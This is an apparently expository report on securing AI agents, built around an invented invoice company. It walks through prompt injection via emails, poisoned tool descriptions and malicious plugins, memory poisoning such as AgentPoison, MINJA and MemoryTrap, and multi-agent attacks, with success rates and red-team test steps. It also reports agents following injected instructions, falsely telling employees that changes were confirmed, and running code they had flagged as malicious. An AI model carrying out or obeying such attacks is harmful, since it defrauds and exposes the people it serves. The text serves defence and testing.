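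The harder problem for Sinha and colleagues' position is the definition of red teaming as emulating an adversary. The honest supplier who writes "please ignore my last message" isn't an adversary, and neither is someone who asks an image generator for a picture of a boss. A team that followed the definition strictly would test the thief's email and skip the supplier's. In practice they don't apply it that strictly, since they include harms to users' mental health.

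The invoice company would do better with one team than two, because separate teams could each miss an attack like EchoLeak, which depended on faults in both the model and the software. The team would need instructions that include failures no attacker causes, and access to the accounts department as well as the code.

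## Tool permissions, 2023 to 2026

The invoice company now gives its assistant a tool that submits payments to the bank, although an employee still approves each one. It also adds three tools: one sends replies to suppliers, one reads and edits supplier records, and one looks up exchange rates on another company's server. The assistant now has five tools, including the mailbox tool. It has become an agent, and an email that manipulates it can do much more than mislead an employee.

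### The six steps of a tool call

A single payment by the agent takes six steps:

| Step | What happens | What an attacker can influence | Authority in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | The software shows the model each tool's name, purpose and expected inputs | Whoever writes a description can put instructions in it | None yet |
| Choice | The model writes a request to use the payment tool | Any text the model has read, such as an email, can affect the choice | None yet |
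| Arguments | The model fills in the account number and the amount | An email can supply false values | None yet |
| Credentials | The software attaches a key that identifies the company to the bank | The attacker rarely sees the key but gets the use of it | The company's |
| Execution | The tool's program sends the order | A flaw in the program may let unusual arguments do something else, and a malicious program can misuse all its access | The company's |
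| Returned text | The tool's reply goes back to the model, which decides what to do next | Anyone who wrote part of the reply can put instructions in it | None until the next call |

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions are authorised, so security teams also have to check whom an agent is acting for. Hardy's compiler had the same problem with its permission to write files. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a review of attacks on agents, recommends treating the model as an untrusted code generator, which means that other software should check its requests before carrying them out.

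A permission check on a tool call has to include the arguments. Some coding agents run a few supposedly harmless commands, such as one that searches files, without asking the user. In October 2025 Will Vandevanter of the security firm Trail of Bits showed that certain options make these commands start other programs, according to SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026). The agents had checked the command's name but not its options. Similarly, permission to "make payments" is much broader than permission to pay registered suppliers up to $5,000.

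### Paths from a stranger's text to a payment

Each of the company's five tools seems reasonable by itself. The danger becomes clearer in a graph that runs from the sources an outsider controls to the actions that could do harm:

```
Untrusted sources                   Possible harmful actions

supplier's email ──┐             ┌──> send an email to an outsider
                   │             ├──> send text to the rates server
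                   ├──> model ───┤
                   │      ^      ├──> change a supplier's bank details
rates server ──────┘      │      └──> submit a payment
                          │
                 private supplier records
```

Two sources and four actions give eight paths. Another source would add four more, and another action would add two. Dehghantanha draws a similar graph, labels each arrow with the attacker's technique and the conditions it requires, and marks the arrows that a defence could block.

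Some attack paths involve more than one action. Suppose the company has installed the short program suggested earlier, which compares the account number on each payment order with the supplier's record. A thief's email makes the agent change the account number in the record. When the agent later submits the payment, the two numbers match, and the employee who approves it sees nothing unusual. The company requires employees to telephone the supplier before changing bank details, but the records tool doesn't enforce this rule. Testing the payment tool alone would not reveal the attack, because the check itself works.

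### Two rules for cutting the paths

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that an agent is vulnerable to data theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found such leaks since April 2023, including ChatGPT's plugins, Slack and Google's Bard. The vendors fixed nearly all of them promptly, usually by blocking the external communication, as Microsoft could with EchoLeak. But vendors can't do this for users who combine tools from different suppliers.

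A single tool can also have all three properties. GitHub offers a tool that lets agents read public comments, read private code and publish proposed changes. An attacker could post a comment with instructions that lead the agent to publish private code in a proposed change.

It isn't always obvious which tools can send data outside the system. If the invoice company removed the email tool, the agent could still send another supplier's prices to the rates server by putting them where a currency code should go. Willison's test is whether a tool can make any web request, even one that loads an image. The company could keep the rates tool and largely prevent this leak by making it accept only currency codes from a fixed list.

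The trifecta covers stolen data, whereas the invoice company is mostly worried about stolen money. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to harmful actions. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

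An agent that needs all three should not work without supervision, such as a person's approval. The invoice agent does need all three, so the company has to restrict one of them:

| Properties kept | Restriction | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | An employee confirms every payment, record change and outgoing message | Staff time |
| A and C | The agent has no access to supplier records or the bank | It can't pay invoices |
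| B and C | The agent reads only messages from verified, trusted suppliers | New suppliers need another route, and a thief may take over a trusted supplier's mailbox |

Meta's rule allows an agent to change configuration during a session. For example, it might search the web with no access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files. Any instructions it picked up on the web are still in its context, the text it has read so far, but it can't send the files out. The instructions could still distort its answer, and Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't prevent such misinformation. The rule also doesn't prevent an agent's own mistakes or a user's careless approval.

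Meta claims that the rule reduces the severity of attacks "deterministically", but this holds only if tools are labelled correctly. If the company labels the rates server as trustworthy because it only returns numbers, four paths disappear from its graph but still exist in the system. Meta illustrates the rule with hypothetical agents and gives no test results, so there is little evidence of how often developers label their tools correctly.

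### Separating the plan from the data

The Rule of Two removes whole capabilities, which severely limits an agent that has to read emails in order to pay people. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, a more selective design that divides the work between a planning model that is never exposed to untrusted text and a second model that reads this text but has no tools.

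Suppose an employee asks the agent to pay this week's invoices. The planning model sees only that request and writes a short program:

1. Fetch this week's emails.
2. Have the reading model extract the supplier's name, the invoice number and the amount from each one.
3. Look up the supplier's account number in the records.
4. Submit the payment.

Ordinary software runs the program and tracks where each value came from. Before each tool call, it checks the values against a policy, which might require that account numbers come from the supplier records. Such a policy would stop a false account number in an email from reaching the payment tool. An email also can't add a fifth step that sends the price list to a stranger, because the emails arrive after the program is written. CaMeL resembles a database's prepared statement in this respect.

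The email can still supply a false amount. To prevent this, the company would need another policy, such as checking the amount against a purchase order. CaMeL's guarantee is therefore only as good as the policies written for it, and it doesn't make the reading model's summaries accurate.

The CaMeL defence also makes agents less useful. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks involving email, banking and travel, an agent with CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without it. An earlier version of the paper reported 67% for CaMeL. Some requests don't suit the design, however well it is implemented. If an employee asks the agent to do whatever a supplier's latest email requests, the planner would have to read the email before writing the program, which the design prevents.

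Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, still list limited flexibility during a task as a weakness of this approach. They also note that CaMeL sets its policies for the whole system and that nobody has yet extended it to give each user different permissions. PRUDENTIA, which builds on a similar design called FIDES, lets users influence the policy but asks them about exceptions on every query.

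### Tools that attack the agent

CaMeL's planner still has to read the descriptions of its tools, so the company has to trust whoever wrote them. Many agents now get outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic published in 2024. A provider runs an MCP server, which sends the agent a list of tools and their descriptions, carries out the agent's calls and returns the results. The exchange-rate tool works this way.

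In a poisoned description, the provider hides instructions among the directions for using the tool. For example, the description of the rates tool might include a false instruction about filling in payments. The agent doesn't have to call the rates tool for this to work, because the model reads every description before it chooses a tool. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* includes this among seven new kinds of failure, along with servers that override the behaviour of other, trusted servers. Conventional supply-chain attacks deliver malicious code, but here the attacker only needs to change English text, which a scanner looking for malicious code would probably miss.

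A provider can also change a tool's description after the user has approved the tool. In April 2025 the security firm Invariant Labs demonstrated this with a tool that offered a random fact of the day. According to SmarterArticles, the user had approved both this tool and a legitimate one for WhatsApp. The fact tool's description was later replaced with instructions for using the WhatsApp tool. The agent then used that tool to send the user's message history to the attacker's number, in what looked like an ordinary message.

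Microsoft recommends treating tool descriptions as code, by pinning the version in use and reviewing any change before accepting it. This would have exposed the fact tool. It wouldn't help if the rates server kept its description but began returning instructions along with the rates, so the company also has to treat returned text as untrusted.

Tool registries offer limited protection. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* reports that nine of eleven MCP registries accepted a malicious test entry. OX Security also found a weakness in MCP's design that led to ten published vulnerabilities in various products. According to SmarterArticles, Anthropic replied that the behaviour was intentional, which leaves each product's developers to protect against it.

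### OpenClaw and its plugins

These problems appeared together in early 2026 in OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. The developer Peter Steinberger released it in late 2025 as Clawdbot. It connects to messaging apps and runs around the clock, and Kaspersky's *Don’t get pinched* notes that it needs complete access to the operating system for all its features to work. In one demonstration, a researcher emailed an injection to an inbox that OpenClaw could read, then asked the agent to check the mail. The agent, which had all three parts of Willison's trifecta, handed over a private key from the computer.

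Users extend OpenClaw with plugins called skills, which anyone could publish on a marketplace called ClawHub. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that a skill has the same authority as the agent. Installing one gives it access to the agent's files and logged-in accounts.

Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026), a security firm's audit of the marketplace, found that most of the malicious skills had professional-looking documentation that said users first had to install another program, which stole passwords. On Windows, the program came in a password-protected archive, which antivirus software can't scan. Two other skills were harder to spot because they really did search a betting market, but a hidden command in the search function gave the attacker control of the computer. Another skill posed as a weather tool and sent the agent's stored credentials to an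 outside address.

### What the published counts measure

Microsoft gives three figures to show how quickly these risks grew: 99 published vulnerabilities in MCP-related software in 2025, and 512 vulnerabilities and 336 malicious plugins in OpenClaw. Its summary doesn't give their sources, and they aren't equally reliable.

The figure of 99 matches an analysis by Arve Kjoelen, a former head of security at McAfee. *MCP Security Through the Lens of CVE Data and Breach Analysis*, a blog post by the security vendor Helmet, describes it as a study of 99 entries in the public CVE list. About 60% were command injections, an old mistake with well-known fixes, in which a program passes text to the operating system and the system runs part of it as a command. According to the same post, many of the largest MCP-related breaches don't fit the list, because the software worked as designed and the model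 followed the wrong instructions. The figure is therefore a poor measure of how often agents are manipulated.

The figure of 512 vulnerabilities has much weaker support. Kaspersky dates the audit to late January 2026 and says that it classed eight of the vulnerabilities as critical. *Second security audit (Medium article)*, an AI-assisted review of OpenClaw's code, traces the number to Argus, a report produced with automated scanners and AI. The review concludes that none of the eight critical flaws could be exploited as described, because the scanners had matched suspicious patterns without considering protections elsewhere in the code. In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser found a similar problem when they used AI to search more than 19,000 collections of MCP server code. Only 4.1% of the vulnerabilities the AI identified were exploitable.

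Microsoft also counts CVE-2026-25253 among the 512. This serious flaw let a malicious web page take over a user's agent. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* credits the discovery to researchers at another firm, DepthFirst. The page could steal the token that controlled the agent, switch off its safety controls and run commands. The attack worked even when the agent accepted connections only from the computer it ran on, because the victim's browser made the connection.

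So OpenClaw did have serious flaws, even if the Argus figure is unreliable. OpenClaw's *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public* gives better numbers, though the project has an interest in how they look. Between January 10 and April 30, 2026, the project received 1,309 vulnerability reports, rejected 746 as invalid and published 535, which is still more than the Argus figure of 512. Of the 109 reports labelled critical, it rejected 95.

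The figure of 336 malicious plugins is close to Koi's count, but several groups counting at about the same time got different results. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw* reports a count by the researcher Paul McCarty, and *ClawdPwned* is an academic audit that used OWASP's list of risks.

| Count | Malicious skills | Skills examined | Share |
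|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first audit | 341, of which 335 from one campaign | 2,857 | 11.9% |
| Koi, by February 16, 2026 | 824 | Over 10,700 | About 8% |
| McCarty, early February | 386 | Not given | |
| *ClawdPwned* | 49 judged likely malicious | 2,556 | 1.9% |

The counts may differ because the marketplace was changing daily and the auditors used different definitions of "malicious". Even at the lowest share, about one in fifty, someone who installed ten skills at random would have had about an 18% chance of getting at least one malicious skill (1 − 0.981¹⁰). But people don't choose at random, and the attackers imitated popular tools.

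### A review of 21 permission systems

Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposals from 2024 to 2026 for controlling what an agent's tools may do, all of which let individual users influence the permissions. Six of the 21 state no threat model, so a company can't tell which attacks those systems are supposed to stop.

Among the systems that have a threat model, the most common adversary is the agent itself, which is assumed to be well-meaning but liable to make mistakes or follow injected instructions. Six treat outside tools as possible attackers, while some others explicitly trust them. A system that trusts its tool providers isn't designed to stop attacks like the fact-of-the-day attack, even if it handles malicious emails well. Only one of the 21 considers the company running the agent a possible adversary.

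Michael and Roesner looked for three qualities in each system: little work for the user, precisely defined policies, and enforcement that doesn't rely on a model's judgement. Every system had at least one, but none had all three. No one had proved that the code enforcing the policies was correct, although this code is a small part of an agent and would be a good place to start such proofs.

Permissions also tend to last too long. Only six of the 21 systems clearly let users change or withdraw a permission after granting it. The commercial agents that Michael and Roesner tried in May and June 2026 were generally better at this, with exceptions. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for desktop work, new sessions didn't inherit folder permissions, but old sessions stayed in the history and regained their permissions when the user reopened them. Michael and Roesner found no way to withdraw these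 permissions within the app. Cowork may have changed since, but a red team can easily check other agents for the same fault.

### What a red team lists and tests

For the invoice agent, the work starts with a list of credentials. The team compares what each one allows with what the task needs. The entries here are invented:

| Credential | What the task needs | What the credential allows | When it expires |
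|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Reading the accounts inbox | Reading and deleting mail in every shared inbox | Never |
| Supplier records | Reading bank details | Reading and editing every field | When an administrator removes it |
| Bank | Submitting payments to registered suppliers | Submitting payments to any account | After one year |

The excess permissions in the third column are useful only to an attacker. Removing the right to edit supplier records, for example, would block the theft in which the agent changes the record before it pays. The team should test these limits by sending requests directly with each credential, because an agent that declines to edit a record may still have a credential that permits the edit.

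The team next tests ordered pairs of tools, since text from the mailbox can affect a payment in a way that a payment can't affect the mailbox. An agent with *n* tools has *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs, which is 20 for the company's five tools and 380 for an agent with twenty. A tester can put a harmless, unique phrase in the text that one tool returns, give the agent an ordinary task and check whether the phrase appears in the arguments of another tool. Pairs that pass the phrase along can be joined into longer chains, such as mailbox to records to payment. If time is short, the team should begin with pairs that connect an outsider's text to an action that moves money or data.

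A phrase that gets through shows only that the path is open, so the team still has to try injections on that path and adapt them when they fail. A phrase that doesn't get through in one task may get through in another. The team should also ask the agent, as an outsider might, what tools it has and what inputs they take. Microsoft's red team found that many of its most damaging attacks depended on these details, which it often got just by asking.

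Finally, the team checks which permissions remain after the task ends. It reopens an old session, tries last week's credentials, and removes a tool to see whether its key still works. If the company stops using the exchange-rate service but leaves the service's server connected, the agent will keep reading that server's tool descriptions, and whoever controls the server next can change them.

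## Persistent memory, 2024 to 2026

The invoice agent now keeps notes on its suppliers, so employees don't have to explain every month that one of them bills quarterly. These notes are a form of persistent memory, which is stored information that an agent carries from one session or task to later ones. But persistent memory also means that a stranger's email can affect a payment long after the email is gone.

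### What the agent remembers

Only the first of these four kinds of memory disappears when a session ends:

| Kind | In the invoice agent | How it reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| Current context | The employee's request and every email and tool result so far | The model reads all of it |
| Saved notes | A file of short remarks about suppliers | Software loads it at the start of each session |
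| Searchable store | Thousands of records of past invoices | Software retrieves the few that best match the task |
| Shared files | A payments guide that staff also edit | The agent opens it when a task calls for it |

Software searches the store by converting each record into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then picks the records whose embeddings are closest to that of the current request.

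All lasting kinds of memory are written, stored, retrieved and used. An outsider can influence the writing step most easily, because the agent chooses what to save from a session that may include the outsider's email. Outsiders usually can't access the store itself. They can partly influence retrieval through the wording of a false memory. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) reworded their false memories to resemble the requests that should retrieve them. The outsider is absent when the model uses the memory, but the text is then in the model's context and can influence what it does.

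### A false bank detail in the notes

Suppose a thief emails the company in March, posing as a real supplier. The thief writes that the supplier has a new bank account and that the company's accounts team has confirmed it by telephone, but gives no instructions and requests no payment. The agent saves both claims in its notes, and an employee later deletes the email.

In April, the real supplier sends an invoice with its usual account number. The agent reads its notes, concludes that the invoice is out of date and changes the supplier's record to the thief's account. The program that compares payment orders with supplier records finds a match. The agent tells an employee that a colleague has already confirmed the change, and the employee approves the payment.

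Every email the agent handled in April was genuine. An investigator who read only the April session's log would find an odd note but no sign of who caused it.

The thief also needed to succeed only once. An ordinary injection has to work when the model first reads it, but the note can take effect whenever any employee uses the agent to process an invoice from that supplier. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes this as separating compromise from execution, and warns that retrieval becomes dangerous when the surrounding software authorises payments. Unlike poisoned training data, a poisoned note doesn't change the model, so the company can remove the note once someone finds it.

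### AgentPoison and MINJA

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) assumed an attacker with a lot of access, who could write records into the store and knew how it computed embeddings. The attack optimised a short trigger phrase so that any request containing it got an embedding far from those of ordinary requests. The poisoned records contained the same phrase, so they were the closest matches to requests with the trigger. Requests without it retrieved normal records.

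*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MINJA, an attack that removes the need for write access. The attacker needs only an ordinary account on an agent whose users share one memory. In a medical example, the attacker asks about patient A and adds a remark that A's data is now filed under patient B. The agent repeats this reasoning in its answer and stores the exchange. The attacker then repeats the question, shortening the remark each time, until the stored question looks normal but the stored answer still switches the patients. When a doctor later asks about patient A, the agent retrieves these records as examples and copies them.

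| | AgentPoison | MINJA |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Can write to the store, and needs the trigger in a user's request | An ordinary user of a shared memory |
| Amount of poison | 2 to 20 records, or 0.04% to 0.3% of the store | 23% to 25% of the queries sent |
| Intermediate step | 81% of triggered requests retrieved only poisoned records | 98.2% of attack queries produced a malicious record |
| Attack success rate | 63% | 76.8% |
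| Effect on normal tasks | Accuracy fell by less than 1% | Under 2 points, but 10 points on multiple-choice questions |

AgentPoison's attack had its final effect, such as a collision in a driving simulation, in 63% of cases. The often-quoted success rate of over 80% is for retrieval.

MINJA's figures depend heavily on what else is in the memory. In the main tests, the memory started either empty or with four records, so the malicious records had little competition. Dong and colleagues also varied the number of harmless queries. Raising that number from 25 to 100 cut the success rate from 68.9% to 31.1% on one medical database, but the rate stayed above 80% on another and in a shopping task.

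*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports a sharper drop. With an empty memory, MINJA succeeded 62% of the time against GPT-4o-mini and 53% against a small Llama model. With six legitimate records in memory, two of them about the targeted patient, the rates fell to 6.67% and 0%. The retest used a single pair of patients and only two poisoning queries per attempt, so it doesn't show that agents with records already in memory are safe. But a red team that tests a freshly installed agent will probably overestimate the risk from this kind of attack.

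### Newer models

Pulipaka and colleagues tested an attacker much like the thief, who can only put text in a document that the assistant reads. They measured three rates separately, and multiplying them gives the chance that the whole attack works:

P(success) = P(written) × P(retrieved, if written) × P(used, if retrieved)

For false memories meant to change an agent's actions, when a separate program manages the memory and the later task is related to it, multiplying the rates for the three steps gives 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.055 × 0.94 × 0.60) and 63% for DeepSeek V4 (0.825 × 0.95 × 0.80). Most of the difference comes from the first step. Whether the later task was related also mattered a great deal, since the software retrieved the false memory in at least 94% of related tasks but at most 18% of unrelated ones.

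They also tried 25 attacks on the public versions of ChatGPT and Claude, and 24 worked on each. They had picked the 25 from attacks that had already succeeded, so the result confirms that the problem exists in real products but doesn't show how common it is.

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *MemHarmBench*, studied a case close to the invoice company's. A note told an agent to name a different payee in future expense summaries. They then removed the note, started a new session and asked for a routine summary. Among cases where the agent had retained a rule from outside content, it followed the rule 59% to 76% of the time. In more than half of these cases it also completed the task with no visible fault. These percentages describe what happens after a rule gets into memory. Getting one there was easier in this test than in ordinary use, because the first task explicitly asked the agent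 to adopt a working convention and the agent got a second try if it saved nothing.

In the newest test, reported in *MemoryDojo* (November 2026), Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues added malicious text to one tool result, then had an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna carry out a series of ordinary tasks with each of five memory systems. With text tailored to each system, the attack succeeded in the original session in 4% to 26% of runs. It succeeded at least once in a later session in 30% to 71% of runs, so testing only the original session would have missed much of the harm.

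A history of about 50 harmless conversations weakened the attack considerably. Against Letta, a system that keeps some entries permanently in the model's context, the attack succeeded in about 10% of the original sessions but never in a later one. Against Memora, which links facts to records of past sessions, the attack affected only 5.3% of later tasks, but 45% of runs included at least one affected task. The 45% figure is more relevant for a company worried about a single large payment.

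### MemoryTrap

Cisco's researchers gained access to the memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, through a software installation. A user asked the agent to set up a project downloaded from the internet. The agent offered to install the packages the project needed, and the user agreed. One package ran a script during installation, as the package manager allows.

The script overwrote the memory file of every project on the computer. Claude Code loaded the first 200 lines of each memory file into its system prompt, the standing instructions that carry the most authority. The script also changed a settings file so that the attacker's text entered the model's context before each prompt, and it switched automatic memory back on whenever the user started the program. In the demonstration, the agent then advised storing secret keys directly in source code and gave no warning.

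In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, Idan Habler, one of the researchers, stresses how ordinary the workflow looked. Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50, so they no longer have special authority. It also told Cisco that it deliberately lets scripts running as the user change settings and memories, and that users are responsible for checking what they install. A script with those rights could do plenty of damage without touching the memory, but altering the memory made the attack persistent, because deleting the downloaded project would have left the altered files in place.

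### Contamination within one session

An attacker can also influence an agent gradually without storing anything in its persistent memory. Microsoft calls this session context contamination. Early in a session, the attacker introduces data that biases later steps, and no single step triggers a safety control.

Suppose the invoice agent handles a whole day's mail in one session. An attacker emails in the morning to say that a supplier is changing banks, apologises at noon for delays caused by the change, and sends an invoice with a new account number in the afternoon. By then the agent may treat the new number as expected. Microsoft's red team found such attacks highly effective and hard to detect, but gave no success rates.

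Closing the session removes this contamination, unless the agent first saves a summary of the day. A tester can measure the contamination by giving the last invoice to a fresh session and comparing its decision with the original session's. One control Microsoft suggests is limiting how much outside content can build up in a session, which the invoice company could do by starting a new session for each supplier.

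### Testing across sessions

*What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026) points out that the main benchmarks for prompt injection mostly stay within a single session. To find the false bank detail, a red team has to test over several:

1. **Plant.** Give the agent a realistic history, then email the false detail from an outside address. Keep an identical agent that never receives the email, for comparison.
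2. **End the session.** Delete the email and search the memory for the detail, including reworded versions.
3. **Start a fresh task.** Ask the agent to process a genuine invoice from that supplier, without mentioning the account.
4. **Measure activation.** Record whether the software retrieved the detail, and whether the agent changed the record, submitted a payment or told an employee that someone had confirmed the account.
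5. **Delete and repeat.** Remove the note as an employee would, then run the task again in another new session.

The team should carry out the third step even if it found nothing in the memory. When Wang and colleagues planted rules through images on web pages, the system followed the attacker's rule in six later tasks even though the check had found no stored copy of it.

A test should also vary the delay between the attack and the later task. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, four unrelated sessions lowered the attack's success rate only from 70% to 60%. When Yang and colleagues tested Letta, an attack had no effect on later sessions if the memory already held a long history, but an attack on an empty memory still affected about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later. Harmless work may therefore protect an agent much better if it is done before the attack rather than after.

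Deletion is the step a company is most likely to get wrong. An agent that acts on a false memory may copy it into a record of what it did. In Yang and colleagues' tests with tailored text, 37% to 63% of the later sessions that retrieved poisoned memories retrieved at least one such copy. The invoice agent could have copied the thief's account number into the supplier's record, a monthly summary and the shared payments guide. The deletion has worked only if the agent now behaves like the one that never received the email.

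### Defences against a plausible lie

Many defences try to stop bad entries from being written. Pulipaka and colleagues added optimised instructions not to save memories from outside content. With these instructions, Kimi K2.6 saved false preferences 6.2% of the time, down from 95%, but an adaptive attack raised the rate to 64.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at zero in the same test.

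The thief's email is a harder case because it contains no instructions. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested plain false statements on his own company's memory product. Its filter caught 83% of indirect prompt injections but none of 360 false statements. Those statements made up 1.2% of the memory and reduced the share of questions answered correctly from 85% to 30%. The attacker knew the questions in advance, but a thief can easily guess that an invoice agent will look up account numbers. As Karunanidhi argues, a filter generally can't tell a false statement from a true one by its text alone.

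A provenance label records where an entry came from, which doesn't require judging whether the entry is true. Karunanidhi's product ranked memories by similarity to the question plus a bonus for trusted sources. At the default setting, the bonus could offset a similarity gap of at most 0.175, but the false statements gained 0.32 by imitating the questions, so the labels had no measurable effect. A larger bonus worked, but when the correct answers also came from untrusted sources, the system ignored them too and accuracy fell to 4%. The invoice company would have the same problem, since suppliers' real bank details also arrive by email.

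Labels can also get lost. If the agent summarises the thief's email, the summary may look like the agent's own knowledge. Habler calls this trust laundering in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026). *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) recommends capping an entry's trust at that of its source, however convincing the text, and applying the same cap to anything derived from the entry. A tester can check this in the second step by looking at the label on the saved note.

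Habler also recommends expiry dates and quick quarantine of corrupted entries. Expiry limits how long a false note lasts but doesn't help if the agent uses the note before it expires. Researchers have also begun to work on repair. *MemAudit* (2026) searches for poisoned records after an attack, and the method in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) gradually reduces the influence of suspicious memories. A company that uses either should still run the deletion test.

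For bank details, a strict write control is more dependable than any of these. The agent can keep notes on suppliers, but the payment tool takes account numbers only from the supplier records, and only an employee who has telephoned the supplier can change those records. The false note may survive the first three steps of the test and mislead the agent in the fourth, but the payment still goes to the supplier's real account.

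## Messages between agents, 2024 to 2026

The invoice company now adds two more agents. One checks suppliers' bank details, and the other handles disputes by reading suppliers' complaints, looking up what happened and reporting back. The invoice agent becomes the orchestrator, which assigns the work and is the only agent that can lift a hold on an invoice or submit a payment. An employee still approves each payment. This division follows least privilege because the agent that reads complaints can't pay anyone, although it can send messages to the orchestrator, which can submit payments.

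### What a receiving agent can check

An orchestrator usually sends another agent a task in plain language. The other agent returns a result and a status report, such as "finished" or "access denied", and the orchestrator uses both to choose the next step. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) distinguishes the data agents exchange from the metadata, which includes status reports, error messages and progress notes. Metadata is valuable to an attacker because it influences which agent acts next.

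Suppose the dispute agent reports that the finance manager has agreed to release a supplier's invoice. The company needs to check three things about that message:

- **Sender:** whether the dispute agent really sent it. Software can check this if each agent signs its messages with a secret key.
- **Authority:** whether the dispute agent may request a release. Software can check this if the company keeps a list of permissions.
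- **Origin:** whether the claim came from the manager or from the supplier's email. The message doesn't show this, and a summary can easily mix the two.

As with emails, the invoice agent's model can't settle any of these from the wording alone. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the same weakness in OpenClaw, where an agent reads its owner's instructions and messages from other people's agents in a single context.

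### Chains, trees, stars and complete networks

The arrangement of the agents determines which of them can exchange messages. In a chain, each agent communicates only with its neighbours. In a tree, agents report to a parent, which reports to its own parent. A star sends everything through one central agent, as the invoice company does. In a complete network, every agent can message every other. With six agents and two-way links, the arrangements compare as follows:

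| Arrangement | Links | Most links between any two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 5 | 5 |
| Tree (two branches at each level) | 5 | 4 |
| Star | 5 | 2 |
| Complete | 15 | 1 |

### False identities and borrowed permissions

A compromised agent can pose as another agent or claim permissions it doesn't have. Microsoft calls this inter-agent trust escalation, and it works when the orchestrator accepts such claims without checking them. Sometimes the attacker doesn't even need to compromise an agent. Suppose a dishonest supplier has sent an inflated invoice and an employee has put it on hold:

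| Step | Permission in use |
|---|---|
| The supplier emails a complaint with a line, worded like an internal note, saying that the finance manager has settled the dispute | Anyone may email the company |
| The dispute agent summarises the complaint and reports the dispute as settled | The dispute agent may report on disputes |
| The invoice agent lifts the hold and submits the payment | The invoice agent may lift holds and submit payments |
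| An employee sees an invoice with no hold and approves it | The employee may approve payments |

The supplier has used the invoice agent's permission, which makes that agent a confused deputy. The rule that account numbers must come from the supplier records doesn't prevent this, because the money goes to the supplier's real account.

Triedman and colleagues tested a more dangerous version. In the simplest case, a user asks a multi-agent system to show a file that contains a fake error message, stating that the file must be run as a program to open. The file-reading agent returns this text, and the orchestrator treats it as a real error. The orchestrator then sends the file to the agent that runs code, and running the file gives the attacker control of the computer.

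They tried this on three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, using models from OpenAI and Google, and ran each combination of settings and wording ten times. When the attack began on a web page, it succeeded 45% to 64% of the time on average, depending on the orchestrator. (The plain averages of the rates they list for each model are higher in most cases, at 49% to 77%.) Three older prompt injections succeeded at most 1% of the time.

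That comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the older injections were fixed templates that nobody had adapted to these systems. The false error message is arguably an indirect prompt injection too, though it targets the coordination between agents.

More worryingly, refusals by individual agents didn't protect the system. GPT-4o never ran the hostile code when a user asked for it directly, but in MetaGPT it ran it in 90% of the web attacks. In some Crew AI runs, the coding agent marked the code with a warning that it was malicious, then reported success to the orchestrator, which told the agent to run the code. In an AutoGen run, one agent refused to write the hostile code, another wrote it with a comment not to execute it, and a third executed it.

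### Altered messages

An attacker may also be able to change messages as they travel between agents, particularly if the agents run on different servers. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with AiTM, an attack in which the attacker controls only the messages reaching one agent. The attacker's model read the intercepted messages, wrote instructions for the victim and revised those instructions after each exchange.

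The test systems had three agents in the chain and the complete network, and two parents with two children each in the tree. The chain ran in one direction, and the attacker intercepted messages to its middle agent. These are the attack success rates in AutoGen:

| Arrangement | Changing the answer to a biology question | Adding a function that scans the user's files to a program | Making the system refuse a biology question |
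|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 93.1% | 95.2% | 96.3% |
| Tree | 40.7% | 90.4% | 93.7% |
| Complete | 43.9% | 96.3% | 94.9% |

The arrangement made a large difference only to the biology answers. He et al. suggest that other agents can notice and challenge a changed answer, while an extra function doesn't stop a program from working.

The victim's position also mattered. In the complete network, attacking the third agent to speak instead of the second raised the success rate on biology answers from 43.9% to 95.3%. In ChatDev, a system that imitates a software company, attacks through the agents playing the chief executive and the product chief never worked, while attacks through the programmer succeeded 60% to 69% of the time. ChatDev specifies the goal and output of each phase, which may have limited what the earlier agents could pass on.

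### Why chains do badly in one study and well in another

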